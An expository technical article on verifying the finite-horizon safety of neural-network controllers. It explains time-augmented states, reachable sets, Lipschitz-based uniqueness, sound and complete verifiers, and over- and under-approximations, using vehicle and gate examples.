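# Time-augmented states and reachable sets in the safety verification of learned controllers over a finite horizon

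## Learned controllers and the finite-horizon safety question

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as steering angles for a car or motor currents for a robot arm. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from equations. A learned controller is a neural network trained either by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by imitating a slower method that takes more computation. Before such a network controls a heavy machine, engineers need to know whether it can ever steer the machine into a forbidden situation. Often they need to know this only for a fixed span of time, such as the next five seconds of a braking manoeuvre. This is the finite-horizon safety question, and verification is the attempt to answer it by proof.

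### The vehicle and the obstacle

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies a car that has to get past an obstacle in the middle of the road. This example is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the car at one moment: its position (x₁, x₂), its heading x₃ and its speed x₄. The action u is what the controller commands, here an acceleration u₁ and a turning rate u₂. The dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) give the rate of change of the state for each state and action. One simple car model comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, whose latest results Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*:

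ẋ₁ = x₄ cos x₃,  ẋ₂ = x₄ sin x₃,  ẋ₃ = u₂,  ẋ₄ = u₁ + w

The term w is a disturbance, an unknown error of at most 10⁻⁴ in either direction.

A policy π maps the current state to an action, u = π(x). "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a controller, and the two words mean the same thing here. Substituting the policy into the equation gives ẋ = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. The system and its policy together form the closed loop. A trajectory is the curve x(t) that the state follows from a given start.

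The safety question has three more parts. The initial set X_init contains the states from which the car may start. The horizon T is the time up to which safety matters. The constraint function h assigns each state a number, with h(x) ≤ 0 for allowed states and h(x) > 0 for forbidden ones. The allowed states form the constraint set, and the forbidden states form the violation region. For a round obstacle of radius r, a natural choice of h is r minus the car's distance from the obstacle's centre, which is negative outside the obstacle, zero on its rim and positive inside. If there are several requirements, h can be the maximum of their individual constraint functions.

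With d for the disturbance as a function of time, and x(t; x₀, d) for the state at time t after a start at x₀, the closed loop is safe over the horizon if

∀ x₀ ∈ X_init, ∀ d, ∀ t ∈ [0, T]:  h(x(t; x₀, d)) ≤ 0.

All three quantifiers are universal, so one bad combination of starting state, disturbance and time refutes the claim. Reinforcement learning optimises the expected reward over a distribution of starting states, and a policy can do very well on that average while failing from a few of them. The quantifier over d treats the disturbance as an adversary. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, call this treatment robust but potentially pessimistic because it lets an uncertain constant, such as the car's mass, change from one instant to the next. The formula also doesn't require the car to move,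 so a parked car satisfies it, which is why many benchmarks add a separate requirement to reach a goal.

The cruise-control benchmark in the ARCH-COMP report gives a numerical example of the formula. A car follows another, the leading car brakes, and the gap between them must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the follower's speed v for T = 5 s, so h(x) = 10 + 1.4·v − gap. The follower starts between 10 and 11 m along the road at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the leader starts between 90 and 110 m. The smallest possible starting gap is therefore 79 m and the largest required gap is 52.3 m, so every permitted start has at least 26.7 m to spare. A network with five layers of 20 neurons issues a new command every 0.1 s, and whether the gap stays large enough for the full 5 s depends on those commands.

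### One trajectory for each start

The formula requires each initial state and disturbance to determine a single trajectory, so that there is only one state at time t. Lipschitz continuity guarantees this. A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, which means its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input.

Standard neural-network policies are Lipschitz continuous because they alternate linear layers with activation functions, typically ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), tanh or the sigmoid. None of these functions has a slope above 1, and each linear layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. The product of those factors is a finite, though often very large, Lipschitz constant L_π for the whole network. The policy loses this property when a step after the network selects one of several discrete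 options. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, networks score nine possible advisories and the system issues the one with the highest score, so an arbitrarily small change of state can switch the advice from climb to descend.

If the dynamics f are Lipschitz with constant L_f, the closed loop inherits the property, as Zou and colleagues show in two steps:

‖f(x, π(x)) − f(y, π(y))‖ ≤ L_f (‖x − y‖ + ‖π(x) − π(y)‖) ≤ L_f (1 + L_π) ‖x − y‖.

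Under a Lipschitz condition, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives exactly one trajectory from each starting state or, with disturbances, one for each pair of starting state and disturbance signal. Without the condition, a starting state can have several trajectories, and it makes no sense to ask whether "the" trajectory is safe. For example, ẋ = √x with x(0) = 0 has the solutions x(t) = 0 and x(t) = t²/4.

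The trajectory also varies continuously with its starting state. By Grönwall's inequality, two trajectories of a closed loop with constant L, under the same disturbance, are at most e^(Lt) times as far apart at time t as they were at the start. With L = 2 per second and t = 5 s, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound allows two trajectories that start one millimetre apart to end 22 metres apart, though they may stay much closer. Continuity still ensures that a connected set of starting states stays connected as it moves, and Zou and colleagues' argument about what continuous policies cannot do relies on this.

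The car model above is not Lipschitz over all states, because the effect of a change in heading grows with speed. It is Lipschitz over any bounded range of speeds, which is enough as long as the car stays within that range. For polynomial dynamics in general, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) recall in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* that each initial state has a unique solution on some largest interval of time, which may end before T if the state grows without bound. Digital controllers usually sample the state at fixed intervals and hold each command until the next sample. The trajectory is still unique, but between samples the car's future depends on the held command as well as on its current position, heading and speed.

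Many tools work in discrete time, with a step δ and N steps such that Nδ = T. The whole question then fits on one line:

x_{k+1} = x_k + δ (f(x_k, π(x_k)) + ε_k),  with h(x_k) ≤ 0 required for k = 0, …, N, every x₀ ∈ X_init and every permitted disturbance ε_k.

The discrete-time system is different from the continuous one. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) warns that a tool's performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over to discrete time, because the closed loop behaves differently. The discrete safety question also ignores what happens between steps. At 30 m/s with a step of 0.1 s, a car travels three metres between checks.

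### Simulation against proof

Simulating a controller from many starting states can miss failures, because each simulation checks only one trajectory and X_init contains infinitely many starts. The starts that fail may occupy a very small share of the initial set. Zou and colleagues trained continuous policies on the obstacle task with existing reinforcement-learning algorithms, and one of these policies seemed to satisfy the constraint in the routine evaluation from random starts. They then placed the car on the centre line and one centimetre to either side of it. The policy had learned to steer left from the left and right from the right, but near the middle it blended the two and drove straight ahead, which led to a violation from starts spanning less than a centimetre of road.

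Suppose such a strip is 5 mm wide on a road 5 m wide. A random starting position then has a one in a thousand chance of falling in it, and there is a 37 per cent chance that a thousand random simulations all miss it. If failure also requires a speed within a similarly narrow range, the chance per simulation falls to one in a million.

Continuity partly solves this problem. If one simulated trajectory stays at least a metre from the obstacle, Grönwall's inequality guarantees that all sufficiently close starting states are safe too, so enough simulations would cover the whole initial set. But with the factor of 22,000 from above, "sufficiently close" means within about 0.05 mm, and the number of simulations multiplies with each added state dimension. Practical verifiers instead propagate whole sets of states at once.

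Searching for a violation, known as falsification, is still worthwhile on its own. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that it scales better than verification and needs fewer assumptions, but offers no guarantee when it finds no violation. Any violation found in simulation also needs checking, because simulators round and approximate. The CORA team, whose tool is one of those in ARCH-COMP, first runs random simulations and then confirms any violating run with set-based analysis.

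### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every system it labels safe is safe, and complete if it labels every safe system safe. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that simulates for an hour and returns "safe" if nothing went wrong is complete, because a safe system never produces a violation, but it is not sound. A safety argument needs soundness, so most practical verifiers give up completeness. They compute an over-approximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If that set avoids the violation region, so does the system. If the set overlaps the region, the verifier returns "unknown", because the system may never reach any state in the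 overlap.

How complete a verification method can be depends on the horizon. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether a network-controlled system ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even when the controlled system only copies the network's output into the next state. In their proof, the network carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can compute anything other computers can, so deciding whether the loop ever reaches the target would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts.

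A finite horizon removes this obstacle. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) to finitely many polyhedra. If the dynamics do the same, one can in principle compute every step exactly and stop after N steps. For a broad class of nonlinear systems in continuous time, *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) shows that the problem is decidable up to a numerical tolerance δ. The algorithm returns either that the system is safe or that a version of it perturbed by δ is unsafe. Even the easiest cases in that analysis are NP-complete, so every known algorithm for them can take exponential time.

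Every such proof covers only the modelled f, π and range of disturbances, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the true dynamics are often unknown or too complex to model accurately. The network in the proof is also idealised, because verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, in an order that can depend on the hardware. A workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris where requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran up against the limits of the physical hardware. A larger disturbance set can account for some of the mismatch, but it makes the verifier return "unknown" more often.

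### What a network in the loop changes

For a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu with a classical linear controller u = Kx, the closed loop is ẋ = (A + BK)x, and a single matrix, e^((A+BK)t), maps every initial state to the state at time t. It maps a box of initial states to a slanted box that we can compute exactly, so checking whether that box intersects an obstacle at any given time is routine.

Each neuron in the first layer of a ReLU network divides the state space along a plane, with a different linear rule on either side. The ARCH-COMP controller for the car model above has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and 500 planes can cut a four-dimensional state space into up to 2.6 billion regions. A small initial set touches few of them at first, but the controller acts 50 times in its ten-second run, and the set may split again at each step. Even for a single use of a ReLU network, deciding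 whether it can map a given input region into a given output region is NP-complete. The familiar tests for linear loops do not apply either. Deciding whether a loop settles to rest is NP-hard in general even when its network has only one neuron, according to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025).

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes two bodies of work that developed separately. Control theorists had studied closed loops without neural networks for decades, while much of the recent work on networks treated them in isolation, as in image classification. Bounding a network's output for a given range of inputs is not enough to establish whether the closed loop is safe, because the output affects the next input and any looseness in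 the bound carries over to the next step.

Verification tools have progressed unevenly. In discrete-time tests by Akinwande and colleagues, their tool certified the cruise-control benchmark in half a second, but none of the six tools they compared could handle a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Manganaris and colleagues observe that many tools accept only fairly small feedforward networks, while robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

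Analysis can run forward or backward. Forward analysis starts from the initial set, follows every possible behavior of the closed loop up to time T, and checks that none enters the violation region. Backward analysis starts from the violation region, finds the states that lead into it, and checks that X_init contains none of them. Most methods for network controllers use forward analysis, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which combines the two. Both must track when the system can be in a given state, and the simplest way to do that is to make time part of the state.

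## Adding time to the state

The time-augmented state is the pair (x, t), where the clock t starts at 0 and runs at rate 1. With g(x) short for f(x, π(x)), the closed loop becomes

ẋ = g(x),  ṫ = 1.

Zou and colleagues introduce the pair (x, t) for their proofs. Their augmented initial set consists of the pairs (x, 0) with x in X_init, and a pair (x, t) is allowed if h(x) ≤ 0. For a vehicle moving in the plane, a plot can use two axes for position and a vertical axis for time. A parked obstacle then appears as an upright column, and the vehicle's path past it appears as a curve that rises beside the column.

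A finite horizon also needs the clock to stop. Let F(x, s) be the state that the closed loop reaches s seconds after leaving x. Zou and colleagues' truncated transition function moves a pair forward by s seconds but never beyond T:

F̃((x, t), s) = (F(x, s), t + s)  if t + s ≤ T,
F̃((x, t), s) = (F(x, T − t), T)  if t + s > T.

With T = 5 s, a pair at t = 4.2 s that runs for 2 s moves for 0.8 s and then stops. The formula (F(x, r), t + r) with r = min(s, T − t) covers both runs that end before T and runs that reach it. The minimum is continuous in s and t, and F is continuous, so F̃ is continuous too, even when the clock stops. After T seconds, every pair has reached time T, whatever its starting time.

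### Problems that change with time

Adding time to the state matters more when the problem changes with time. A rocket that burns fuel on a fixed schedule gets lighter, so the same thrust accelerates it more at 60 s than at 10 s, and its dynamics have the form ẋ = f(x, u, t). Its position and speed alone no longer determine its later motion. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) makes the general point that the behaviour of such a system at a given state depends on when it reached that state.

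Adding the clock to the state removes the dynamics' separate dependence on time. The dynamics become f̃((x, t), u) = (f(x, u, t), 1), a function of only the augmented state and the action. A policy π(x, t) that changes with time is an ordinary function of the augmented state, and substituting it into the dynamics gives a time-invariant closed loop. The translation neither adds nor removes trajectories, as *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) explains for discrete time. If a solution χ of the time-dependent system passes through x at time t, then (χ(t + s), t + s), as a function of s, solves the augmented system from (x, t). Dropping the clock from any augmented solution gives a solution of the original system.

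Constraints that change over time can be handled the same way. In the second driving task of Zou and colleagues, a vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed. If it starts at c with velocity v and other cars must stay at least r away, the constraint function for a car at position p is h(x, t) = r − ‖p − (c + vt)‖. The forbidden pairs (p, t) form a slanted column, which leans further the faster the vehicle drives. This set of pairs stays fixed as the vehicle moves, so it describes the whole encounter.

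*Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives the general method. It pairs each state allowed at time t with t, then collects the pairs from all times into one set. The allowed region may split or disappear over time, as long as the collected set contains its own boundary. For instance, a gate that opens at 3 s has to count as open at exactly 3 s. A single Lipschitz function of (x, t), such as the signed distance to the set, then describes the constraint. The same method applies to targets, and *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) defines both its targets and its safe regions as sets of state-time pairs from the start. A requirement to be in a parking bay at some moment between 20 and 30 s becomes the set of pairs whose state is in the bay and whose time is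 in that interval, and the trajectory has to reach at least one of them.

A time variable can replace another state variable only if the engineer knows in advance how that variable changes over time. If an oncoming vehicle may drive at any speed between 10 and 12 m/s, time alone does not determine its position, so the model must also include its speed as a state variable or a disturbance.

### Trajectories that never meet

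In the augmented space a trajectory cannot return to a pair it has left, because the clock only runs forward. Two trajectories from different starting states cannot meet either. Both facts follow from a property of the map

Φ(x₀, t) = (F(x₀, t), t),  for x₀ in X_init and 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

If g is Lipschitz with constant L, then Φ is one-to-one and continuous, and its inverse is continuous on the set of pairs that the system reaches.

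For the proof, take two starting states x₀ and y₀, and let D(t) be the distance between their trajectories at time t. Grönwall's inequality limits how fast this distance can grow and, with time reversed, how fast it can shrink:

e^(−Lt) D(0) ≤ D(t) ≤ e^(Lt) D(0).

Suppose Φ(x₀, t) = Φ(y₀, s). The clock readings agree, so t = s. The states also agree, so D(t) = 0, and the left-hand inequality gives D(0) = 0. Hence x₀ = y₀, and Φ is one-to-one.

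Φ is continuous because F varies continuously with the starting state, by the right-hand inequality, and with time, since each trajectory is a continuous curve.

For the inverse, let reached pairs (zₙ, tₙ) with starting states xₙ approach a reached pair (z, t) with starting state x₀. At time tₙ the trajectory from x₀ is at F(x₀, tₙ), so the left-hand inequality gives

‖xₙ − x₀‖ ≤ e^(LT) ‖zₙ − F(x₀, tₙ)‖.

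Both zₙ and F(x₀, tₙ) approach z, so the right-hand side goes to zero and xₙ approaches x₀. This completes the proof.

The set of reached pairs therefore has the same shape as X_init × [0, T], apart from stretching and bending. A single starting state gives a curve with two ends. A disc of starting states gives a solid column, possibly twisted, and a ring of them gives a tube with a hole down the middle. Zou and colleagues' result on continuous policies concerns holes of this kind.

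The proof also works for time-dependent dynamics, provided L bounds the effect of a change in the state at every time. With disturbances, it works for each disturbance signal separately, but different signals can bring different starts to the same pair. The inverse may also be useless in practice, because distances can shrink by the factor of 22,000 from the earlier example, so two starts one metre apart may end less than 0.05 mm apart.

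In discrete time the property can fail because different states can have the same successor. The solutions of ẋ = −10x are x₀e^(−10t), which approach zero but never meet. The discrete version with a step of 0.1 s is x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.1·(−10x_k) = 0, so every starting state reaches zero after one step. The same happens to the system ẋ = u when a controller sets u = −10x and holds each command for 0.1 s. For the update x_{k+1} = x_k + δg(x_k), where g has Lipschitz constant L, states cannot merge if δL < 1. Two states x and y with the same successor satisfy ‖x − y‖ = δ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ δL‖x − y‖, which then implies x = y. The Lipschitz constant of a learned policy is often too large for this condition.

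### A circle and a helix

A point (x, y) in the plane moves according to ẋ = −y, ẏ = x. Starting from (1, 0), it follows (cos t, sin t) and returns to (1, 0) at T = 2π, so its path in the plane is a circle.

With time added, the path is (cos t, sin t, t), one turn of a helix. It starts at (1, 0, 0), passes through (−1, 0, π) and ends at (1, 0, 2π), the same position at a later time, so the curve does not close. If a round obstacle of radius 0.5 sits at the origin, the circle cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. The helix also winds around the column that the obstacle forms over time, but because its ends are free, it can shrink back along itself to its starting point.

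A second point that starts at (0, 1) traces the same circle a quarter turn ahead. In the augmented space it follows its own helix, and the two points are always √2 apart at any given time. If the initial set is the entire circle, the helices from all its points form a tube of height 2π around the column. This tube contains closed loops, such as the initial circle at t = 0. Adding time opens the loops that a trajectory makes by returning to an earlier position, but loops already in the initial set remain closed.

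### A clock for the policy

So far, time has been added only to the analysis. Zou and colleagues study a policy π(x), a network that does not take time as an input, and adding time to the proof does not change that network. A policy π(x, t) receives the time as an extra input, both in training and in use, so it may respond differently to the same state at different times. Analysing such a policy requires the augmented state. The augmented state is optional if the policy does not take time as an input and the environment does not change with time.

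A policy that only has to avoid violating a fixed constraint does not need time in its state. Each state has a longest time for which any choice of actions can delay a violation. A policy that always moves to a state where this time is as long as possible stays safe until T whenever any policy can, and it is the same policy for every T. This argument is exact in discrete time with finitely many actions. Adding time to the state becomes useful when the constraint moves or when the policy must also achieve something by a deadline.

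*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the environment, in which every action leads to the next copy. A policy that can't observe the time has to act the same way in every copy, although the best action may differ. In the paper's simplest example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which gains 1 point for the jump and loses 1 point for every step afterwards. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last step, but a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state must either jump at once or never jump. With ten steps, jumping at once gives a total of −8, so never jumping is better.

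Another example involves risk. A car waits in a queue nine slots from its exit and earns a reward only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, 0.8 against 0.5. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if the queue stands still succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking at once gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The best action in the same place therefore depends on the time left. With time in the state, the best policy overtakes near the deadline, at a collision risk that a hard constraint would forbid.

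Leaving time out of the state can also harm training when the final policy doesn't need to know the time. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a grid with two rewarding cells and a limit of three steps. The best policy, which depends only on position, is to walk to the nearest reward if it is close enough and otherwise to stay put. But the agent that couldn't observe the time mixed updates from runs that timed out with updates from runs that continued, and it learned to value cells from which no reward was within reach. It always set off for the nearest reward, even with too little time to arrive. On simulated robots, adding the remaining time as one extra input improved performance and stability on many of 19 tasks, most clearly when the agent did not discount later rewards.

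One of those robots, a one-legged hopper, learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, which maximised the distance it covered. A requirement that the robot stay upright only until T can permit this. When the time limit is only there to make training convenient, Pardo and colleagues recommend leaving the clock out of the state and including the rewards that would have followed in the value of the last state. A hopper trained this way on episodes of 200 steps kept going for at least a million. In *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting*, Wei, Fauß and Chapman (2021) found the same distinction in risk-averse control, where the optimal policy varies with time on a finite horizon but not on an infinite one.

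### Other coordinates that record the past

Time is one of several quantities that researchers add to the state. Most of the others record something about the trajectory so far.

A flag added to the state can record whether a violation has ever happened. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) use a variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the system first visits a hazardous region. They assign a cost only to that first visit, which turns the probability of ever visiting the region into an expected sum of costs that standard methods can handle. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) combines a flag with a cost budget that starts at z₀ and falls by the cost of each step. The paper proves that the augmented system reaches its goal, with no violation flagged and the budget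 not below zero, exactly when the original system reaches its goal, avoids the unsafe set and has a total cost of at most z₀. In simulations, policies trained on this single reaching task had costs up to 57 per cent lower than those of existing methods, at comparable success rates.

A running maximum is a state coordinate that stores the worst value so far of a quantity h, with the update z_{k+1} = max(z_k, h(x_k)). Once the update has included the final state, z ≤ 0 means no violation occurred. Wei and colleagues use such a coordinate for stormwater systems, to limit the average peak overflow in the worst few per cent of cases. The current water level is not enough to compute this average, because the same level may follow a dry week or a flood.

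A budget measures how much longer the system may violate a constraint. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish hard constraints from soft ones, such as a battery's recommended temperature range, which a vehicle may leave briefly, although doing so causes wear. Their budget z starts at Q seconds, falls at rate 1 while the system violates the soft constraint and otherwise stays constant. One computation covers every Q, and Q = 0 gives the ordinary problem in which all constraints are hard. The budget's rate of change jumps from 0 to −1 at the constraint's boundary, which makes the value function discontinuous, so they replace the jump with a narrow ramp. For Q > 0, they add a correction that keeps the computed set of successful starting states inside the true set.

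A policy may need the remaining budget as an input for the same reason it may need the remaining time. *Saute RL* (2022) shows that the optimal policy depends on the budget, and that a single policy trained on randomly chosen budgets can work for all of them. Adding the budget to the state leaves little extra to learn, because the rule for updating it is known. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use this in an algorithm that tracks accumulated violation and needs to estimate only the original transitions. Over T interactions, its total violation and its shortfall in reward both grow roughly like √T, the best possible rate. *Saute RL* imposes an infinite penalty once the budget is gone, but Yu and colleagues use a bounded one, so their method limits total violation without forbidding it.

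The table compares these coordinates with time for a system that runs in continuous time under a Lipschitz policy.

| Added coordinate | When it stays constant | Can different pasts lead to the same augmented state? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Never, before T | No |
| Violation flag | Always, except at the first violation | Yes |
| Running maximum of h | While h sets no new maximum | Yes |
| Violation budget | While the soft constraint holds | No |

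Of the added coordinates, only time changes along every trajectory. On the circle around the central obstacle, the flag never changes, the running maximum stays at its first value and the budget remains full. Adding these three coordinates still leaves the path a closed circle, so none of them can replace time in the helix example.

### What the extra coordinate costs

Adding time to the state adds a dimension, and Fisac and colleagues note that the computation required by grid-based methods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They therefore developed a method that handles moving targets and constraints without treating time as another state variable. This is possible because time evolves trivially compared with other coordinates. For the same reason, *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* borrows the phrase "d and a half-dimensional" for a time-dependent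 system with d state variables.

Adding time to the state can also cause unnecessary calculation. If neither the dynamics nor the policy depends on time, a trajectory from x follows the same path whether it starts at 0 s or at 3 s, so one calculation is enough for both. But (x, 0) and (x, 3) are different points in the augmented space, and a method that treats them as unrelated repeats the calculation.

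The augmented system has no equilibria either, because its time variable always increases. Newman, Lucas and Stefanovska (2018), in *Limitations of the asymptotic approach to dynamics*, point out that it also has no periodic orbits and that every solution goes to infinity. Worse, a smooth change of coordinates that preserves time can turn any such system into any other with the same number of variables. This follows from the one-to-one property, since labelling each pair by its starting state turns every trajectory into a vertical line, whatever the dynamics were. For example, the map (x, t) → (e^(2t)x, t) carries the trajectories of ẋ = −x, which converge to zero, onto those of ẋ = x, which diverge from one another.

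Stopping the clock at T does not restore the equilibria, because it makes every pair (x, T) a resting point, whether or not the original system would rest at x. An engineer who wants to use an equilibrium, or a region that trajectories never leave, therefore has to look for it in the original state space.

The loss is less serious for the finite-horizon question. The change of coordinates that straightens the trajectories also bends the constraint set, so it still makes sense to ask whether a trajectory enters the violation region. Stability also has finite-time substitutes. Newman and colleagues simulated an oscillator from 50 evenly spaced starting angles, driving it with a random signal that exists only on [0, T], which leaves its long-run behaviour undefined. When the signal was weak, the trajectories stayed spread out until T, but above a threshold strength they gathered around a single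 angle.

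## The reachable tuple and the constraint set

Take a closed loop with initial set X_init, horizon T and a range of permitted disturbances d. Its reachable tuple is the set of all pairs of state and time that it can reach:

R = {(x(t; x₀, d), t) : x₀ ∈ X_init, d permitted, 0 ≤ t ≤ T}.

The name comes from Zou and colleagues, who define R for loops without disturbances. Despite the name, R is a set.

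The augmented constraint set contains the allowed pairs:

C̃ = {(x, t) : h(x, t) ≤ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ T}.

If the constraint is fixed, h does not depend on t.

### The containment test

The closed loop is safe up to T exactly when R ⊆ C̃.

Suppose the loop is safe. Every pair in R has the form (x(t; x₀, d), t) for some permitted start, disturbance and time. By safety, h ≤ 0 at every such pair, so R ⊆ C̃. Conversely, suppose R ⊆ C̃. For any permitted start, disturbance and time, the resulting pair lies in R by definition, and hence in C̃, so h ≤ 0 there. The loop is therefore safe.

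The proof is short because containment only restates the three universal quantifiers of the safety formula. Containment is useful in practice because it turns a question about infinitely many trajectories into one about two sets, either of which a computer can replace with a simpler set. A single pair in R that lies outside C̃ refutes safety and gives the time of the violation.

R does not record which pairs belong to the same trajectory. For example, a disc of starting states that turns about its centre once every 3 s has the same R as the same disc standing still, because every slice is the same disc in both cases. A requirement that no trajectory spend more than 2 s at a stretch in the left half holds for the turning disc, where each point stays there for at most 1.5 s, but fails for the still disc. The containment test can't distinguish the two systems because it checks each pair separately.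 A requirement of this kind needs another coordinate, such as a timer.

### Slices and the forward reachable tube

The slice of R at time t is the set of states that R pairs with t:

R(t) = {x : (x, t) ∈ R} = {x(t; x₀, d) : x₀ ∈ X_init, d permitted}.

The slice of R at time t is the set of states x for which (x, t) is in R. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines this slice as the reachable set at time t. Dropping the time coordinate from R keeps each state x that has (x, t) in R for at least one t. This union of all the slices is the forward reachable tube. Mitchell (2007) warns in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that terminology varies. He reserves "reach set" for a single time and "reach tube" for all times up to it, whereas Althoff and colleagues use "reachable set" for both.

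The augmented constraint set C̃ also has slices, C(t) = {x : h(x, t) ≤ 0}, and R ⊆ C̃ means that R(t) ⊆ C(t) for every t from 0 to T. Akinwande and colleagues define safety this way in discrete time. They specify a set of unsafe states for each step, and the slice of R at that step must not intersect it.

A fixed constraint has the same slice C at every time, so C̃ = C × [0, T]. The forbidden pairs form a cylinder along the time axis, as with the parked obstacle. R(t) ⊆ C for every t exactly when the union of the slices R(t) lies in C. The tube therefore gives the same answer as R, so an engineer can drop the time coordinate. Mitchell proves this equivalence for systems with any bounded input.

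A moving or temporary constraint has different slices at different times, so C̃ is not a product. With time as the vertical axis, a moving obstacle forms a leaning column, and a temporary obstacle forms a block that starts or stops partway up. The forbidden set can also widen with time. According to Althoff and colleagues, autonomous vehicles can compute the reachable sets of surrounding road users to predict everything they might do, and then use these sets as time-varying unsafe sets. If another car leaves a known point at 10 to 12 m/s, its possible positions span 2 m after one second and 10 m after five.

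When the constraints vary with time, the tube test is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If the tube avoids every state that is forbidden at some time in the horizon, the system is safe. If the tube contains such states, the system may still be safe, because it may reach each of them only at times when that state is allowed.

### A gate that closes

A point moves along a line at speed 1, so x(t) = x₀ + t. It starts somewhere in [0, 0.2] and the horizon is T = 1. A gate occupies the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6 and is closed from t = 0.7 until the end. A constraint function for this is

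h(x, t) = min(0.1 − |x − 0.5|, t − 0.7),

which is positive only when the point is inside the gate region and the gate has closed.

The slice at time t is [t, t + 0.2]. Its front end reaches 0.4 at t = 0.2 and its back end passes 0.6 at t = 0.6, so the slice meets the gate region only for t between 0.2 and 0.6. Every possible trajectory leaves the region at least 0.1 time units before the gate closes, so the system is safe. The largest value of h on R is −0.05, at the pair (0.65, 0.65).

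The tube is [0, 1.2], which contains the whole gate region. A test that compares the tube with the gate raises a false alarm, because the tube does not record that the point crosses before the gate closes.

If the point can instead start anywhere in [−0.15, 0.2], the slice becomes [t − 0.15, t + 0.2]. Its back end passes 0.6 only at t = 0.75, after the gate has closed, so the system is unsafe. For instance, a point that starts at −0.15 is at 0.57 when t = 0.72. All starts below −0.1 fail, and they make up one seventh of the initial set. The tube is now [−0.15, 1.2] and still covers the gate region, so the tube test returns the same alarm for the safe system and the unsafe one.

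Many tools work between these extremes, computing one set of states for each short interval of time. With intervals of 0.1, the states reached between t = 0.7 and t = 0.8 lie in [0.7, 1.0], past the gate, and the tool can prove that the original starts are safe. With intervals of 0.25, the states reached between t = 0.5 and t = 0.75 fill [0.5, 0.95]. The gate closes during that interval, so the tool has to report a possible collision. The tube is the case of a single interval lasting until T.

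Keeping track of time also helps when disturbances are random. In *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) compute lower bounds on the probability of staying safe among moving obstacles. They report that time-varying certificates give less conservative bounds than existing methods.

### What approximations can prove

For nonlinear systems it is rarely possible to compute R exactly, so tools enclose it from outside or fill it from inside.

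An over-approximation of R proves safety if it lies inside C̃ and is otherwise inconclusive. Suppose a tool widens each slice of the original gate example by 0.05 on both sides. The widened slices clear the gate region at t = 0.65, early enough to prove safety. If the tool widens each slice by 0.15 instead, they clear it at t = 0.75, which is too late for a proof.

An under-approximation is contained in R, so any forbidden pair in it is reachable and proves the system unsafe. If all its pairs are allowed, the system may still be unsafe, because R may contain forbidden pairs outside it. In the unsafe version of the gate example, the inner slices [t − 0.12, t + 0.17] overlap the gate region at t = 0.71, which proves the violation. The smaller slices [t − 0.09, t + 0.14] clear it at t = 0.69, so they miss the violation. A single exact simulation is the thinnest under-approximation, one curve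 inside R.

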